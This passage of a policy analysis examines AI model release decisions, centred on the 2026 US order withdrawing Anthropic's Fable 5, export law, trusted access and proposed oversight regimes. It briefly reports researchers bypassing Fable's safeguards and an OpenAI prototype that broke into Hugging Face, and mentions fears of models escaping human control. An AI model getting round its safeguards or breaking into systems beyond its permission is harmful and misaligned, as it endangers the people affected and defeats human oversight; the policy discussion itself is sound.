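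Wider access still does some good. If thousands of firms can use a model, its owner cannot keep all the economic gains, and the public gets a better idea of what AI can do. Such a release spreads the benefits much more widely than control of the model.

Supporters of open weights also want to spread control, because anyone can run an open model without the developer's permission. Özcan and colleagues cite figures from the code-sharing site GitHub, which hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier, and saw strong growth in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. A separate study estimated that open-source software would contribute about 2.2% to countries' economic output in the long run. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence on advanced open-weight models is scarce, so these figures only suggest what those models'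 benefits might be.

Releasing a model's weights gives control of it to anyone with enough chips, including people the developer would have refused. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. Özcan and colleagues would therefore publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that safeguards or other measures can reduce the risks enough. Many ordinary models could meet that condition, but it would be hard to meet for a model that writes working exploits for beginners.

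The danger of concentrated power is a strong argument for letting outsiders examine what companies do with their internal models. It also supports releasing a model's weights when its dangerous capabilities are modest or already widely available. It is a weaker argument for public hosted access, because a company can sell access to one model to millions of people and still use a stronger one in secret.

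### The benefits are large

At Fable's launch, Anthropic wrote that such models could "do profound good for the world". The company's best evidence came from biology. Its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and they found strong candidates for further work for 9 of the 14 proteins they targeted. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. A study by a separate laboratory supported one of those hypotheses, about a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*.

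These results came from the company that sells the model, and a drug candidate must still go through clinical trials before it can become a medicine. Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients and design accounts for one of those years. Making design ten times faster would save about eleven months. That could still save many lives, but the trials would take just as long.

The public could not buy the model that produced these biology results, because the public version of Fable passed biology research questions to Opus. The results therefore support trusted access much more than public sale. In June, Anthropic planned a trusted access programme that would give a small number of researchers a version of Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

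| Benefit | Who needs the restricted abilities | Would trusted access secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| New medicines and biological research | Research laboratories | Mostly, though small or foreign ones may not get in |
| Safer software | Software companies, security firms, hospitals and volunteers | Partly; many smaller defenders would miss out |
| Programming, analysis and other everyday work | Hardly anyone | No, but a public version with safeguards would |

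Trusted access and a safeguarded public model could thus together provide most of the benefits. Honest users who need a restricted ability but cannot qualify for it lose most, such as a volunteer who has found a flaw and needs an exploit to prove that it is serious. Their losses are a reason to improve the vetting and the classifiers, but would justify removing the safeguards for everyone only if they outweighed the harm the safeguards prevent attackers from doing.

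People who reject release altogether can accept that its benefits are large but argue that they can wait, while a catastrophe can't be reversed. They might add that revenue from one model pays for a more dangerous successor. But some patients will die before a delayed medicine arrives. The case for refusing to release is strongest when the company is well ahead, its safeguards are weak, and defenders or researchers would use the extra time to reduce the danger. It is much weaker when the model is well protected and rivals already sell something similar, because patients and defenders would lose the model's help while attackers used a rival's model.

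## How do governments use the proliferation argument, and who decides on a release?

People have used the nuclear comparison to argue for restricting AI chips, for selling them, and for sending international inspectors into AI companies. In June 2026 the American government went further by forcing a model off the market three days after its launch. Congress had passed no law on when the government may do this, so the case became the main precedent for who decides on a release.

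### What each side takes from the nuclear comparison

At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A month earlier, President Donald Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25% of the revenue. The comparison fits in some ways, since advanced chips are scarce, the seller cannot take them back and the buyer's government is a military rival. It fits less well in that chips are not themselves weapons, and Chinese companies also want them for shopping sites and chatbots. Amodei did not apply the comparison to Anthropic's own product, which the company sells to the public in many countries. Anthropic also benefits if its Chinese rivals are short of chips.

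People who favour the sales can also draw on nuclear history. They argue that Chinese developers who use American chips will stay dependent on American suppliers, much as American officials expected Atoms for Peace to bring them influence. But a chip gives the seller less leverage than reactor fuel does, because it runs for years after the sale. Even so, a laboratory that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying newer chips.

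In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed that the most ambitious AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea the next month. OpenAI's leaders wanted their version to be able to restrict how widely a company deploys a model, which would give it more power over commerce than the IAEA has ever had. The IAEA inspects power stations but does not license them or decide what suppliers may sell.

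American export policy has treated chips and models differently. The government first restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which resembled nuclear export controls more closely than any earlier policy had. Close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries faced limits, and countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights.

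The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, saying that it "would have stifled American innovation". According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the promised replacement could range from stricter worldwide licensing to controls aimed at places where smugglers trade chips. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to publish open weights, in the hope that the rest of the world would build on American models, but left the choice between open and closed release to the developer. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, so the government was restricting access to chips while promoting open weights, which nobody can recall once they are published.

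China's government also promotes open models, which it presents as a way of sharing AI with poorer countries. The offer resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to share peaceful technology, but without inspections. Publishing weights also benefits Chinese laboratories commercially, because it wins them foreign users whom they lack the chips to serve. In November 2026, however, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Chinese officials could consistently believe that today's open models are safe and that later ones may not be, but if they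 are wrong about today's models, the published weights will still be in circulation.

John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, made the most literal comparison on 30 June 2026, when he likened the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The same day, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to sell Fable 5 to the public again. No government would let a company sell a nuclear weapon to the public, however good its safeguards, so American policy evidently was not based on the comparison.

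### The order to withdraw Fable 5

Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict before June. Anthropic had tried to stop the Pentagon from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". No American company had received that label before, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Even so, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos against foreign adversaries.

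On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It instructed the NSA's director to use classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Chatham House reports that lobbying cut the period from 90 days. The tests measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

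The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department found another way to stop a release. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States and even if the person worked for Anthropic. American citizens could still use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality at short notice, so it shut them down for everyone.

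In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate prompt was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around some of Fable's safeguards. An unnamed official gave a further reason in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, saying that the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and that Fable had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

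The official's reason is the better one. A few weeks' delay would give defenders the kind of head start Helen Toner recommends, letting them repair their systems before attackers of any nationality got access. Lutnick's concern would justify excluding particular foreign users. Neither reason explains why the order formally barred users such as a British hospital but still allowed American criminals to subscribe.

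Other explanations also circulated. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with it. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman) adds a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. The government published no explanation of its own, so outsiders could not tell whether it was responding to a danger, a leak or an earlier dispute.

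### From a prohibition to informal approval

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of American companies and agencies, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. Vetted users therefore regained the version with fewer safeguards before the public regained Fable. The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to sale the next day.

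By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. According to Sobhan, the company had also agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with officials on future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic promised designated officials earlier access to any model that significantly advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power for government testing. The company and the department negotiated these terms in private, so another developer could not tell from them what it would have to do.

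OpenAI had planned to offer its new GPT-5.6 models to everyone, but at the government's request it opened them on 26 June only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a post quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general launch.

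The administration then began to influence trusted access as well. In July CNBC reported that officials were dictating which organisations could use new frontier models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's procedure (S&P Global, 2026).

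That statement makes it hard to call the procedure voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as a de facto system of involuntary preapproval, and the Center for American Progress, which has very different politics, reaches the same conclusion. Under a formal licensing system, an applicant would at least know what the test was, how long a decision would take and where to appeal.

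The framework that the order required might have answered those questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

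In September the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for documents about the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that by early November officials had declined to produce the key documents. There may be good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but that reason does not apply to the deadlines, the right of appeal or the kinds of model the framework covers.

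### Was the danger new?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, because every company's safeguards have similar weaknesses. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. In later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, did identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

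If those results are right, the bypass gave Chinese intelligence nothing it could not get from a Chinese company. Anthropic was losing sales when it ran the tests, which gave it an interest in the outcome, but other researchers could check the results because the models were available. The results cover only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, and a determined attacker might get more with the same technique. Three days after the launch, officials could reasonably have wanted time to find out. Anthropic says that by 30 June government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

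Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it within days, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said the bypass had only enabled secure code review. Stamos feared that American companies would stop offering models for defensive work if such work could get a product banned.

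The signatories and Anthropic wanted the same result but disagreed about whether Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model. Anthropic still maintained that it was, and claimed only that Fable's safeguards removed this advantage. If Anthropic is right, a bypass that unlocked all of Fable's capabilities would have been serious, and officials had reason to treat even a small one as a warning. If the signatories are right, keeping Mythos from the public achieved less than Anthropic has claimed.

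Hoefer distinguishes two rules a government could apply in such a case. An incremental-risk rule restricts a model only if the marginal risk is substantial. A capability-based rule restricts any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic relied on the incremental-risk rule, and the government did not say which rule it used.

The incremental rule avoids pointless restrictions, but it requires officials to know what every other model can do, including foreign ones. It also has the baseline problem, because each release makes the next one look harmless. The capability rule is much easier to administer and lets a government act before a danger has spread. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so officials could use the rule against almost any company they chose.

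The form of access affects which rule makes more sense. A government that underestimates a hosted model can still order the provider to withdraw it, as Commerce did, so it can reasonably ask for evidence of added risk before restricting it. Open weights can't be withdrawn once they are published, so blocking their release based on capability alone is easier to defend.

### Why export law fits a hosted model badly

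Suppose a paralegal in Toronto asks Fable to summarise a contract. Fable runs in a data centre in the United States and sends back its answer, but the paralegal never receives the model's weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the difficulty in terms of access and possession. Export law regulates moving things between countries, but a hosted service lets people abroad use a model that stays where it is.

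The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers with possible links to weapons programmes. The letter to Anthropic restricted access by every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide requirement.

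The law also treats some transfers inside the United States as exports. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, it has made a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. This rule could cover Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, but it is much harder to apply to customers, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and in 2016 BIS explained that potential access alone is not a release. BIS has also classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

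The government's best response is that distillation might make selling a model's answers amount to releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not count giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export.

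On security, the government's answer is stronger than that reply suggests, because Chinese laboratories have allegedly collected millions of Claude's responses. But that answer only supports limiting suspicious accounts and unusual volumes of traffic, not excluding the paralegal, whose few hundred questions would be useless to a rival.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a particular answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. This theory matches the concern about proliferation more closely because it targets dangerous answers rather than the whole service. Commerce did not use it in its letter, which named the two models but did not identify any controlled item that their answers might help someone build.

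On 18 June, members of Congress asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for controls on emerging technologies. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that the kind of letter the department had sent did not require one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada also sued, arguing among other things that access to a hosted model is not a release.

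The Diffusion Rule would have given the government a clearer power over closed weights, but the administration had rescinded it. With or without the rule, export law does little about published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that export controls can work on them only at particular chokepoints. The government therefore used export law against a model whose provider could monitor users and switch it off, while leaving models that anyone can download outside the controls, which is the wrong priority if the concern is proliferation.

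### The effect on allies

European officials had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, and the directive took it away days later. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models. In France, the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight", as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports.

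That article also points out that, a week before the directive, the US government had insisted in a national security memorandum that no company should be able to switch off an AI system that American forces depend on. Yet it then made Anthropic cut off allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

The directive also worked against the administration's programme, launched in 2025, to export packages of American AI chips, models and other tools to friendly countries. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios that the programme's strategy no longer seemed relevant to the people making decisions (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*). A White House spokesman replied that the government was balancing innovation and national security.

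Customers abroad have few alternatives at the frontier, which limits how much the United States will lose. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* that no other country was close enough in data centres or chip production to worry Washington much. But he expected Chinese open models to become an attractive back-up for some uses, since no government can switch them off. Strict American conditions on nuclear exports similarly sent buyers to Russia. The result could be worse for nonproliferation with AI, because when a foreign bank replaces Fable with a downloaded model, its use is no longer monitored.

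### Who should decide?

Proposals made since June differ in who would have the last word and how much that person or body could do.

| Proposal | Who would have the last word | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | The Commerce Department, acting on a written technical finding | Suspend it for 30 days, renewable only with new evidence |
| Center for American Progress | The president, subject to the courts and perhaps to Congress | Restrict it temporarily |
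| Amodei's November plan | The government, with outside testers and evaluators inside the laboratories | Block risky training and delay the use of much stronger models in AI research |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, in advance | Outlaw whole categories of AI |
| EU AI Act | The company at first, then the European Commission | Order it off the European market |
| Manchester Compact | Each government | None; it would set shared principles |

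The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model, including how severe a flaw must be and how much notice a company gets. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already tests frontier models, would assess the danger. The Bureau of Industry and Security could act only on CAISI's written finding, which would have to reach Congress's commerce and intelligence committees within 48 hours. Separating assessment from enforcement would make it harder for officials to decide first and look for evidence afterwards. However, CAISI would need more money and a confirmed director.

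The Atlantic Council would require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government could suspend a widely used product in an emergency. That standard is sensible for software flaws, where harm usually begins with attacks that someone can stop, but officials would act far too late if a model were helping someone make a virus. A better test would let them act on strong evidence that severe harm was imminent. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable shutdown, which lasted 19 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic could have contested it on the first day.

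The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to any president doing so alone and in secret. It wants Congress to hold hearings and then grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at such legislation. A vote in Congress would give restrictions more democratic authority than an agreement between a minister and a company. But Congress is slow, and its members may know much less about a new model than the people who tested it, so an override is better suited to reviewing a restriction than to deciding whether to impose one.

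Amodei goes further than the two research organisations by proposing measures that would apply before a company had anything to sell. On 10 June he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added evaluators inside the laboratories, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one. These measures could have covered OpenAI's prototype, which broke into Hugging Face. A rule about releases would have missed it because it was never on sale. The measures would also bind American rivals equally, which answers Anthropic's reason for dropping its own promise to pause.

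The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would leave companies and officials much less to decide. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Rules written in advance are harder to bend in favour of a friendly company, but legislators have to guess which traits will matter. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in Reason magazine, argues that the bill's choice of traits is too broad. If so, the bill would remove products people already use in order to prevent superintelligence, which does not exist yet.

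Under the European Union's AI Act, the company initially decides whether to release a model and does not need permission. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce any serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and publishing the weights does not exempt the developer from these duties. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, and it can order a model's withdrawal. Companies therefore have a legal reason to document why they consider a model safe to release.

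Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British law. They cannot stop a release, but they could make national rules work better. If governments agreed on what a company must disclose, a British hospital or regulator might learn about a dangerous bypass of a model's safeguards at the same time as American officials, instead of discovering that it had lost access to the model.

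### Capture, abuse of power and lost competitiveness

Companies can shape a review system to suit themselves. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the August framework while open-source developers largely had not. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic would indeed find it easier than a start-up would to house resident evaluators.

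Publishing the rules would remove the advantage of companies that have already seen them, and limiting the rules to the most capable models would exempt most small developers. Neither step would help developers who release powerful open weights, because they cannot promise to monitor users or withdraw a model. A rule that requires those things will favour companies that host their models, even if they had no part in writing it. This harms competition, but it follows from the difference in risk between open and hosted models and does not prove that anyone has captured the regulator.

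The James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warns that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". For example, the Center for American Progress says that under secret rules an administration could declare the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic makes such fears more plausible, since observers could not rule out that the June order was partly a punishment.

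The institute prefers voluntary testing, in which laboratories share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. Anthropic had already done much of this. It had an agreement with CAISI and had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but it still received an order three days after the launch. Officials found a choke point in export regulations written for other purposes, without any AI licensing law, so declining to legislate does not prevent abuse. A statute with published criteria and access to the courts would at least give a company something to enforce, although it might also make officials more willing to use the power.

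Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raises the third objection, that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models. The delays so far have been short. GPT-5.6's reported approval came 12 days after its preview, and Fable was unavailable for 19 days. A 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the four-to-seven-month lead in hacking ability that closed models have over open ones in the market.

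A government review just before release would use up less of the research lead, because a laboratory can keep working on its next model while officials examine the current one. Chatham House criticizes limits at this stage for the same reason, since they do nothing to slow frontier development. A company waiting for approval can also use the finished model internally, where it may speed up the development of a more dangerous successor. The more a government restricts sales without overseeing work inside the laboratories, the more reason a company has to keep its best model for itself.
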